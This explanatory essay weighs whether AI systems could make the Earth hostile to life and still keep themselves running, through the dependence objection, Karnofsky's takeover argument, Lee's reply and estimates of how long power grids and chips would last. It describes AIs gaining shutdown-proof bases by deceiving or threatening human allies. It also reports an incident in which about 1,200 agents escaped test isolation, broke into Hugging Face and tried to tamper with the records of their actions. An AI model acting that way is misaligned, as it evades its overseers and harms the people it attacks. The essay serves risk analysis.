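# Whether machines could make the Earth hostile to life and still maintain themselves

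## The question and its two conditions

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity involve a machine far more intelligent than any person. Some writers on AI risk think that *human-level embodied machines*, meaning AIs of roughly human skill that can act through robots or other physical equipment, would be enough if there were a great many of them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no more capable than people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together against humanity. Some writers add that, because machines do not need food or breathable air, those that won such a conflict might let the planet become unfit for life without any loss to themselves.

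For machines to make the Earth hostile to life and still maintain themselves, the environment must become one that kills living things, and the machines must stay in repair while it does. Neither condition guarantees the other. A volcanic winter dark enough to ruin every harvest would starve billions of people and leave a hydroelectric dam standing, although the dam could still fail because the people who service its turbines need food. A severe geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that can bring down power grids, would do most of its damage to machines.

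The order therefore matters. If the environment turns deadly before the machines can maintain themselves, the people who maintain them die, and then the machines fail. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument against a scenario common in writing on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. People run the power plants and replace the parts of the grid that break. The processors that run large AI systems last about five to seven years, and their supply chain spans the world, with only a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everybody would destroy all of this, which AI Impacts calls suicide. The *dependence objection* is that an AI that killed humanity would soon fail, because people run the industry it needs.

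AI Impacts grants that a capable enough AI might learn to do the work itself. But to be sure of its skills, it would have to practise on real equipment, and people would notice an AI making its own chips more easily than they would notice it deceiving them. It might instead persuade or force the right workers to carry on, but it would have to do this with a great many people in many countries.

The objection is about what would happen to the machines, so it offers people only limited comfort. An AI that has long-term goals and understands its own supply chain would have a reason to hold back. An AI that overestimated its readiness, or did not care whether it survived, might go ahead anyway, in which case everyone would die and the power would fail some time later.

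### Four outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often conflate four outcomes that differ greatly in how hard they would be to bring about. The first is *disempowerment*, in which people permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they die. The others, in increasing severity, are the death of most people, human *extinction* (the death of every human being) and the end of all biological life.

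In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, some respondents gave a single probability for AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the same question for a different audience. Because the question combined the two outcomes, a respondent who expected people to survive as powerless dependants could give the same number as one who expected no survivors.

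Disempowering people requires the least capability from machines. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Cotra (2026) points out in *Self-sufficient AI* that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical work for them. Such AIs would not need to be able to repair themselves.

Killing most people requires more, though it could also happen incidentally in a failed takeover attempt. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, tries to quantify the gaps between the outcomes. If AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, Greenblatt guesses that there is a 25% chance of human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the overall expected toll to around half of everyone alive.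 Of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, 15 come from the AIs building industry on such a scale that people die as a by-product, perhaps because the oceans boil.

The estimate is no higher because Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight concern for human survival could be enough for the AIs to spare them. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least that much concern at about 85%. A reader replied that 10–15% was the most they could honestly give. The total depends heavily on this one guess about motives, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

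Extinction is harder to cause than mass death because somebody has to find the last survivors. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites older forecasts that reflect this difference. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave chances of 2% and 0.4%. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that has studied what extinction would require, argues that it would not be easy. Extinction would also leave machines with nobody else to repair them. While a few million people were alive, an AI might still make some of them work for it.

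Ending all life is harder still, and the energy needed can be roughly calculated. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) examined what it would take to kill tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C and live on the deep sea floor. They concluded that the oceans would have to boil, and that asteroid winters and the loss of the ozone layer would not be enough. Warming the oceans by one degree takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, which is their mass, 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms, times the heat capacity of water, 4,184 joules per kilogram per degree. Warming them by a hundred degrees takes 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, which Sloan and colleagues treat as a minimum because in practice heat would collect near the surface.

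Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the total equals nearly a million years of present consumption. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which vapour from the warming sea traps more and more heat, might lower the threshold about a hundredfold, to some ten thousand years of consumption.

Machines could fall far short of this and still make the Earth hostile to life in the sense that matters to people. A planet without crops, forests or large animals would be deadly to people even if life continued on the sea floor. The four outcomes also don't have to happen in order. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

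### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Cotra states the repair condition precisely. She defines *self-sufficient AI* as a set of AI systems, together with the physical industry behind them, that could keep making copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. That industry consists of the chips the AIs run on, the factories that make the chips, the plants that power them, and the robots that build and maintain the rest.

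To maintain themselves, the machines would have to keep the power on, repair what breaks, eventually replace what they could no longer repair, and expand. Cotra compares the repair work to the way a living body fights decay. For a while the machines might expand by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the new chips.

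The question about a hostile Earth doesn't strictly require machines to expand, since a machine population that held steady would also have survived. But even a steady population would need the whole supply chain, on a smaller scale, because a chip that replaces a failed one comes from the same mines and factories as an additional chip.

Cotra also expects that the machines will have to adapt to heating and pollution from their own industry. This links the two conditions, because a machine economy that ruined the climate would still have to run its mines and power lines in it.

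The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run every power plant in the world, but people still built and maintained the plants because nobody had given the AI the robots to do it. If everyone then died, the AI might not manage to build and place the robots before the grid failed. Cotra sees the dependence on deployment as a merit. She expects companies to race to automate chip-making and other such work as soon as AI can do it. Anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future, and a definition based on ability alone would hide that disagreement. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, but others dispute this forecast.

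Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar test in December 2024. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he would call an AI general if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had vanished and someone had loaded it into robot bodies. Buterin assumes the AI is given robots, whereas under Cotra's definition the robots, mines and factories must already exist or the AI must be able to build them in time.

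In Cotra's view, AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. They could get part of the way by tricking or coercing people into building what they lacked.

### Closure, tacit knowledge, salvage and lights-out operation

Four terms describe how close a group of machines is to maintaining itself. One is *closure*, a central problem for a 1980 NASA summer study of factories that could copy themselves on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) treats closure as the question of whether a manufacturing system can provide itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. The share of its own parts that the system can make, by mass or by number, measures how close it is to full closure. A village smithy, for example, makes its own tongs, hammers and chisels but needs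 coal and leather for the bellows from outside.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that the system must supply its own energy and control as well as its own parts. They cite studies of manufacturing in space that put closure at 90–96%, for factories that did not have to copy themselves. The remainder was called "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A figure by mass can therefore overstate how self-sufficient a system is, since a robot that makes 96% of itself but has no source of chips cannot make another complete robot.

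Each missing part can also add others to the list, because the machine that makes it has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary suppose that making each part requires, on average, *r* further parts that the system cannot yet make. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *r* is below 1, the list settles at 1/(1 − *r*) times its original length, which is twice as long for *r* = 0.5 and ten times as long for *r* = 0.9. Human industry as a whole can already make all its own parts, since its machines include all the machines that make machines, but people operate them. Freitas and Zachary call the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "unknown".

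*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. A bread recipe gives the quantities, for example, but a baker still has to feel when the dough is ready. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra from June 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers who knew which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong would be gone. An AI that had read every textbook would be in much the same position, unless it had already learned the work on the job.

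*Salvage* means using the chips, solar panels and parts that people left behind until the machines make new ones. It makes the rule about order less strict, because machines that could not make chips when the last person died might still survive if they learned how before the old ones failed. Processors last five to seven years, so the time is short, although unused spares would extend it.

*Lights-out operation* means that a plant runs with nobody on site for at least a shift. *Visiting the "Dark Factory"* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a machine-tool plant in Shenyang at ten in the evening. Hardly anyone was there. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than a dozen large machining centres, and robot arms clamped them in place. At an ore plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean around two big grinding mills while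 operators control production from a centre two kilometres away. The word "unmanned" has long been used loosely. In 1980 the Japanese firm FANUC applied it to a planned robot factory that, Freitas and Zachary report, would have 100 supervisors.

### The question of fact

Whether the dependence objection holds, and for how long, depends on how much of the work of keeping AI running can be done by machines without people, and how fast that share is growing. Later in 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that taking away all the people would still cut output by 100% in every major sector of the economy. Farming is heavily automated, and Cotra estimates that harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, yet the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle if nobody could do any farm work.

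AI research may be the first exception. Cotra thinks today's AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they were doing this research on their own, but she would not be very surprised if they could already make slow progress. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just do it.

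## Karnofsky's argument that human-level machines could defeat humanity

Karnofsky's essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" appeared on Cold Takes in 2022. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this, and asks readers to suppose that people, for some strange reason, keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether such an attempt could succeed against the combined forces of the world.

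Earlier writers had mostly based their arguments on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan any human opponent and invent weapons to overwhelm armies. Karnofsky doesn't reject this scenario, but he thinks the danger remains without superintelligence. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a person. People know roughly what a skilled person can do, but they can only guess what a vastly greater intelligence could do. The interview includes a disclosure that Karnofsky's wife is the president of the AI company Anthropic.

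### The population calculation

Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single program that has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He also assumes that developing it takes far more computing power than running it, much as Windows cost Microsoft far more to develop than a copy costs a customer to run.

His figures come from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a human-level system would need. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Karnofsky supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year.

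This would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion.

The population estimate depends heavily on how much computation is needed to train the system and to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate with the same training figure would cut the population to 30 million. His training figure is about ten times the computation that the report expected to be available in 2036. He says that using all the report's central assumptions would give a larger population than his, but at a later date. The 300 million figure measures an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on the speed of the hardware. A developer who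 had completed the training in three months would own enough chips to run more than a billion copies at once.

Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. If they made themselves twice as efficient, there would be twice as many of them to work on the next improvement. He told Wiblin and Harris that human populations used to grow through a similar loop, in which more people had more ideas, produced more and raised more children. That loop ended when greater wealth stopped leading people to have more children, but an AI developer can still turn money into more AIs.

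Whether the AI version would keep accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each gain in the AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next discovery, and progress speeds up once AIs do all the research. Progress fades if the measure is below 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours Karnofsky's argument, though they come from limited data. The loop might still stall if experiments need more and more computing power as models grow.

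### How many AI workers could run on existing computers

Karnofsky's guess at the computing power needed to run such machines has held up well. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 7 million "digital workers". They started from the chips OpenAI used to run its models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors and could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. From this and ChatGPT's traffic, they inferred that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

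They then estimated how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would imply 80 million workers. However, on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

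At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, the same chips could run about 1.2 million copies around the clock. That is equivalent to 3.5 million people working eight-hour days, or half of Epoch AI's median.

His assumption about training looks much further from present practice. The chips in that estimate would have needed some 270 years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. A reader of the Cold Takes essay also proposed a simple check on the ratio between training and running. A language model usually reads most of its training text once, so the money spent on training would pay for it to write roughly as much text as it had read. Suppose a model has read 30 trillion tokens. At GPT-5's rate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, writing 30 trillion would be a year's work for 15,000 to 150,000 people, far fewer than 300 million.

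The reader expected this ratio to level off as developers ran out of text, and gave only 30% odds that reusing data or generating it artificially would make a big difference. Chan and colleagues report that progress in mathematics and coding has since relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This adds to the cost of training without requiring more human text, so the ratio may be higher than the reader's rule implies.

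Developers now have enough chips for running models to get a large population of AIs without relying on Karnofsky's ratio. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AIs match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Figures for the whole world are rougher. In *Compute as People*, a blogger called Milkweed estimated that the chips installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any given moment, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), also from a personal website, gives 6.8 million for early 2026, based partly on what customers were paying AI companies.

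A more detailed study of the hardware suggests a larger number. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a leading open model. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, which are typical of AI agents working on big tasks. At GPT-5's rate of token use, even the low figure equals 5 to 54 million workers. Capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the range to about 18–180 million by the end of 2026. This conversion mixes two models and assumes that the chips do nothing else, so it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

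If OpenAI's 7 million workers multiplied at the same rate of 3.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 million in about three years, in late 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a rate of 25-fold a year, but only if developers use every gain in efficiency and hardware to run more copies of a model that gets no smarter. They could instead run fewer copies of a smarter model.

AI workers are therefore becoming numerous earlier than Karnofsky assumed, but they can do fewer kinds of work. Epoch AI's 7 million could do only the tasks that AI could already do, while Karnofsky's 300 million could do any remote job. This gap is shrinking quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*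 reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. But GPT-6 still failed at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

### From software to physical power

If AIs existed only on servers, people could unplug them. Karnofsky grants that this would make a takeover harder, and an appendix to the Cold Takes essay describes how AIs might get around it. In his main scenario, companies themselves spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and AIs end up helping to run businesses and perhaps operating large numbers of vehicles, robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, like a population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning.

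The AIs would also need property where nobody could shut them down. Karnofsky thinks human allies could provide it, whether the AIs had won them over with promises, deceived them or threatened them. Such a base could house servers and factories and keep growing until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. In his view, restricting AI to a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because any AI that escaped could use the world's unused computing power.

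All of this requires the AIs to cooperate, and one reader of the Cold Takes essay doubted that they could. The reader argued that AIs would belong to rival companies, each using other AIs to watch its own, and that any method that let AIs verify one another's intentions would help their overseers too. Karnofsky replied to another reader that the essay was only about what would happen if AIs did aim to defeat humanity. He added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if safety depended on hostile AIs failing to work together.

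A recent incident partly supports Karnofsky's argument. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents all belonged to one company, so the incident does not show whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

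### Whether AIs would hold back from ruining the Earth

The idea that victorious AIs might make the planet unfit for people comes from the comments on the Cold Takes essay at LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. A reader had asked how a population of human-level AIs would differ from a population of people with different goals, given that civilisations have collided before. A commenter whom another reader calls Charlie guessed Karnofsky would answer that even North Korea's dictators show some restraint because they want to survive, but that AIs "might be happy to make the earth uninhabitable for human life" because they need different conditions to survive.

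Another reader pointed out that conquerors such as the conquistadors often kept the defeated alive because they were useful, but expected that AIs would soon have no use for people.

In his reply, Karnofsky agreed that the collision of civilisations was a close analogy and said that such collisions are often disastrous for the losers. He said the difference was that AIs might be able to overpower all of humanity at once. He didn't mention habitability, so the argument about conditions for survival is Charlie's and not a premise of the essay.

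Charlie's argument resembles the logic of nuclear deterrence. A dictator who starts a nuclear war has to live with the aftermath, but an AI that doesn't eat or breathe may not care about the fallout. Another commenter's objection about dependence also applies here. Until machines can do their own repairs, self-preservation should restrain an AI much as it restrains the dictator. Charlie's argument explains only why AIs might not be deterred from ruining the planet, not why they would do it.

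Karnofsky is unsure that a takeover would kill everyone even in the worst case. He told Wiblin and Harris that AIs might need only a tiny share of their resources to let people have a good life on Earth, and that a civilisation spreading through the galaxy would need little reason to leave one planet alone. This assumes the AIs can already build industry in space. If they were confined to Earth, keeping it fit for people would take a much larger share of their resources.

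### Lee's reply

Timothy B. Lee accepts much of the argument about software. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in May 2023, he finds it entirely plausible that millions of virtual programmers could rapidly improve AI, but he doubts that this would give them control of the physical world.

One of Lee's examples is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of weapon, but he could not build one himself. The US government needed six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers to build it, and President Truman decided how to use it. Lee also imagines a modern weapons expert who travels back 100,000 years and meets a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would starve or be killed long before making a gun, because modern people get their power from vast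 societies of specialists and the tools they have built up. An AI would need the help of such specialists for months or years, and Lee thinks it would be bad at winning them over, since people trust friends and those they meet in person.

Lee also raises the dependence objection to the scenario in which an AI kills everyone with a virus. In 2023 he wrote that few if any robots could mend a power line or replace a failed server, and that robots themselves need people to repair them. He concluded that any takeover would be "a gradual, multi-decade process", which would leave people time to change course. He recommended keeping people in control of infrastructure and weapons, and being cautious about humanoid robots and self-driving cars.

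In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee replied to Karnofsky's essay. Lee argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would need large factories to equip an army, and that building them would require permits, materials and skilled workers. Lee wrote that officials and employees would notice what the AI was making and stop it long before it could threaten the world. This is a good reply to the version of the argument in which AIs build up their forces in secret. It applies less to Karnofsky's main scenario, in which companies and armies openly build robots for their own purposes and the AIs later turn them against people.

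Lee more or less concedes that scenario. He told another reader that it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes that people avoid putting it in charge. Karnofsky expects them to do it anyway because it is profitable. A third reader objected that Lee's policy would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of robots. Lee and Karnofsky therefore disagree mainly about whether governments and companies would give up those gains.

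Another of Lee's objections applies to the population figures themselves. In the comments on a later essay in Understanding AI, a reader suggested that millions of tireless copies would amount to a super-genius. Lee replied that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. When a reader objected that enough computing power could replace the tests with simulations, Lee answered that a simulation can't reveal that a supplier has sent a part that doesn't match its specifications. A reader then pointed out that engineers use simulations to get new skyscrapers right the first time, and that an AI able to act in the physical world could inspect the parts itself. More copies can reduce the number of physical tests, but they can't do physical work such as pouring concrete or inspecting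 a delivery.

The same limit applies to maintenance, because Karnofsky's 300 million AIs are remote workers. They could work out why a transformer had failed, but they would need robots or people to replace it. If they had a million robots as capable as a human repair crew, 299 million of the AIs could contribute only plans and advice at any given moment, and more chips would only add more planners.

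Karnofsky's argument makes it credible that AIs could disempower humanity if they become as widespread as he expects and cooperate with one another. AIs that already operated businesses, vehicles and weapons might take control without killing many people. But the argument doesn't establish that a world of machines would last. Karnofsky mentions factories and robots at the AIs' base but doesn't work out who would mine the ore, make the chips or keep the power on. He didn't need those details to show that people could lose. AI 2027, a later scenario, has the AIs build a robot economy before they kill people. Karnofsky's population figures can't show how long building such an economy would take, because they are based on computing power and don't cover robots.

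## If everyone died tomorrow: could one AI with two robots rebuild?

Suppose every person on Earth has died and the power stations, data centres and factories are undamaged. The dependence objection is strongest in this case, because the machines have had no time to prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts presented the objection as a reply to him, arguing that both sides can lose a conflict, since the AI would lose its power supply along with the people who ran it.

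Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough to keep the AI running, because most people have such hands and still find some manual skills hard to learn. An AI without long-term goals might not mind shutting down, but it would have less reason to seize power.

One commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter complained that the post overstated the AI's difficulties because its author had never imagined being the AI and trying to solve them.

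### Byrnes's thought experiment

Steven Byrnes tried to answer this question in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about the possibility that a small team could build a superintelligent AI that needs very little computing power. A commenter had objected that robots, solar cells and chips all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that all humans drop dead at once, leaving a single AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and another panel, they can start another copy of the AI. Each robot they build from scavenged parts gives the copies another body. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Byrnes asked, "What exactly is going to break in 'weeks or months'?"

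Byrnes claimed that solar cells work for 30 years and that people report processors lasting for decades. Because the AI couldn't replace its processors for a long time, it would keep them free of dust and run them well below their rated temperature. It would find decent processors in every house on the street and, Byrnes thought, hundreds of millions more in data centres. The robots wouldn't need to be sophisticated. Students have built $20,000 remotely controlled robots that have no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, and a good engineer can make a mechanical hand from common parts. Byrnes granted that the AIs would need a long time to learn to make chips, even by a slower and simpler method than today's factories use, but saw no reason they would need to hurry.

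The commenter answered that the generators would fail, that the grid would collapse within days, and that within two weeks at most the AI would have no power for its chips, however many it had. As evidence, the commenter cited two Reddit threads, one from a forum about surviving zombies. The commenter also thought the first very capable AIs would need more computing power than Byrnes expected.

Byrnes replied that the solar panel was in the story so that the AI would not need a grid. But home solar systems in many places switch off when the grid fails. Byrnes thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries, some wire and the electronics already attached to the panel, and that an AI of von Neumann's ability could do the same.

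The commenter had not realised that the panel was off the grid. Assuming it was, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly", and that it would threaten human existence if its goals were bad.

This didn't settle whether an AI could take over quickly. The commenter had argued earlier that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people are no longer needed, and that killing them is easier. When Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't rise to power as Stalin did, the commenter said that Stalin took years to gain power, relied on allies and inherited a country with working industry, so he never had to create a civilisation from almost nothing.

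In Byrnes's scenario, the AI also starts with its own power supply, two working robots and a mind that fits on a single chip. An AI running in an ordinary data centre when everyone died would probably have none of these. But only one AI, anywhere in the world, would need to have all three.

### How long the power would last

The commenter was right about the grid, and if anything too generous. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, an engineer who had spent months in control rooms around the world, estimates how long unattended North American power plants would keep running. Una wrote it in answer to a reader of The Straight Dope, a newspaper column.

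Coal plants would shut down first. Bulldozers push the coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which carries it to bunkers. The bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours' supply, but output can start to drop after as little as two hours. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expected many coal plants to shut themselves down within 12–18 hours. The simplest gas turbines can run almost unattended for three days, but the pipelines that feed them would probably hold their pressure for only one to three days. Two nuclear operators guessed that a modern reactor might last from a few days to a week. Most hydroelectric plants would last days or weeks, because they run on the water behind the dam and need few controls.

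The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its best plants. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4–6 hours and that most of the United States and Canada would have lost power within 24, apart from a few rural areas near dams. Coal supplied about 51% of American electricity at the time of that estimate. Its share has since fallen considerably, so the first failures might now come later.

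Recent experience doesn't suggest that modern grids are much sturdier. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds while their operators were at work. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control. As generators disconnected, the voltage rose, which disconnected more generators. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time.

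So people could not prevent the collapse, and faster software might have done better, but people did restart the system. Some regions of Spain were without power for as long as 16 hours. Several attempts to restart local grids from their own power stations failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas, with help from France and Morocco. That power would not have been available if everyone had died, because the neighbouring grids would have been down too.

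Nuclear plants would shut down soon after the grid failed, even with more than a year's fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 17 Loss of Offsite Power Subsequent to LOCA* (a LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident) explains that a reactor needs outside electricity for its own equipment and that US rules don't allow it to run without it. In 2015 an American site lost outside power for less than a minute, and both its reactors shut down automatically, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

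Used nuclear fuel would still need cooling. PolicyRisk's *NRC Shelves Long-Term Nuclear Fuel Pool Cooling Rulemaking Effort* reports that American plants are expected to keep at least seven days' diesel for their emergency generators. A petitioner told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that if the grid were down for more than a month, the water in the storage pools would probably boil away and the metal casing of the fuel would catch fire. In its *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2025), the commission denied the petitioner's request for a new rule. If the petitioner was right, the land around many plants would become dangerous to any surviving animals, but machines could avoid it by starting somewhere else.

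An AI that already controlled power stations could keep them running much longer. Una also considered a slower catastrophe in which operators have time to split the grid into islands and switch off less important alarms. Dams could then run until some essential part wore out, and reactors for perhaps a year or more before they needed new fuel. Coal plants had 45–60 days' coal on site, which could last six months or more at reduced output. These estimates depend on skilled staff, so an AI would need robots that could do their work.

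A small dam might be a better base than a rooftop. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Automation* describes hydroelectric stations as fully automatic, and one control room in Lyon runs all the stations on two French river systems. But they still need some care. NS Energy reports that at one group of remotely controlled plants, maintenance crews visited each plant every week.

### Solar panels

Byrnes's claim that solar panels last 30 years is, if anything, cautious for good ones. *Three decades, three climates* (Özkalay, Quest and colleagues, 2025) examined six Swiss solar systems from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their output had fallen by an average of 0.24% a year, and most of the panels tested in the laboratory still had more than 80% of their original power after 30–35 years. *Lifespan of PV Systems Operating for Over 30 Years in High-latitude Regions* (Augusto, Psimopoulos and colleagues,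 2025) reports a loss of 0.5% a year over 30 years in Sweden. If that rate held for 60 years, about 74% of the power would remain, though nobody has yet been able to observe panels for that long.

Cheap materials and heat can make solar panels degrade much faster. Tsanakas, Babics and colleagues (2026) studied panels in a Mediterranean climate, focusing on the worst, which had lost 33% to 70% of their power in 15 years. Özkalay and colleagues found more damage at low altitude, where panels ran up to 20 °C warmer, but they considered material quality more important than climate. An AI that tested panels before carrying them home could avoid most of the bad ones.

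The electronics around the panels are less durable. Nearly all the Swiss systems had needed at least one new inverter, the device that turns a panel's direct current into the alternating current used by the grid. Chips run on direct current, so a good engineer could leave out the inverter but would still need something to hold the voltage steady.

One panel would also produce too little electricity to run a modern AI chip around the clock. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 17 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun produces 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day. The AI would need about ten panels for one H100, plus batteries for the night. With fewer panels, it could run the chip for part of the day and switch it off after dark, which would slow the rebuilding but not stop it.

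### How long processors last

AI Impacts estimates that processors last five to seven years, while Byrnes estimates decades. Part of the difference arises because chips still work after they stop being worth owning. An expert quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) puts the physical life of AI chips at five to ten years and their economic life at three to five. Companies discard working chips because new ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI with no competitors and no new chips would keep using the old ones.

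Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still fully in use after eight years. Sean Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites this against a common claim that GPUs (graphics processors, which run most AI) last three years at most. It traces that claim to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google employee. Google's chips refute the three-year limit, but they can't show that chips last for decades, because AI data centres haven't existed for long enough.

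The most useful long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU running time. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the data, counts 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. Of these, 1,127 failed by losing their connection to the rest of the computer and 3,093 failed through uncorrectable memory errors. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 years gives a failure rate of a little over 4% a year.

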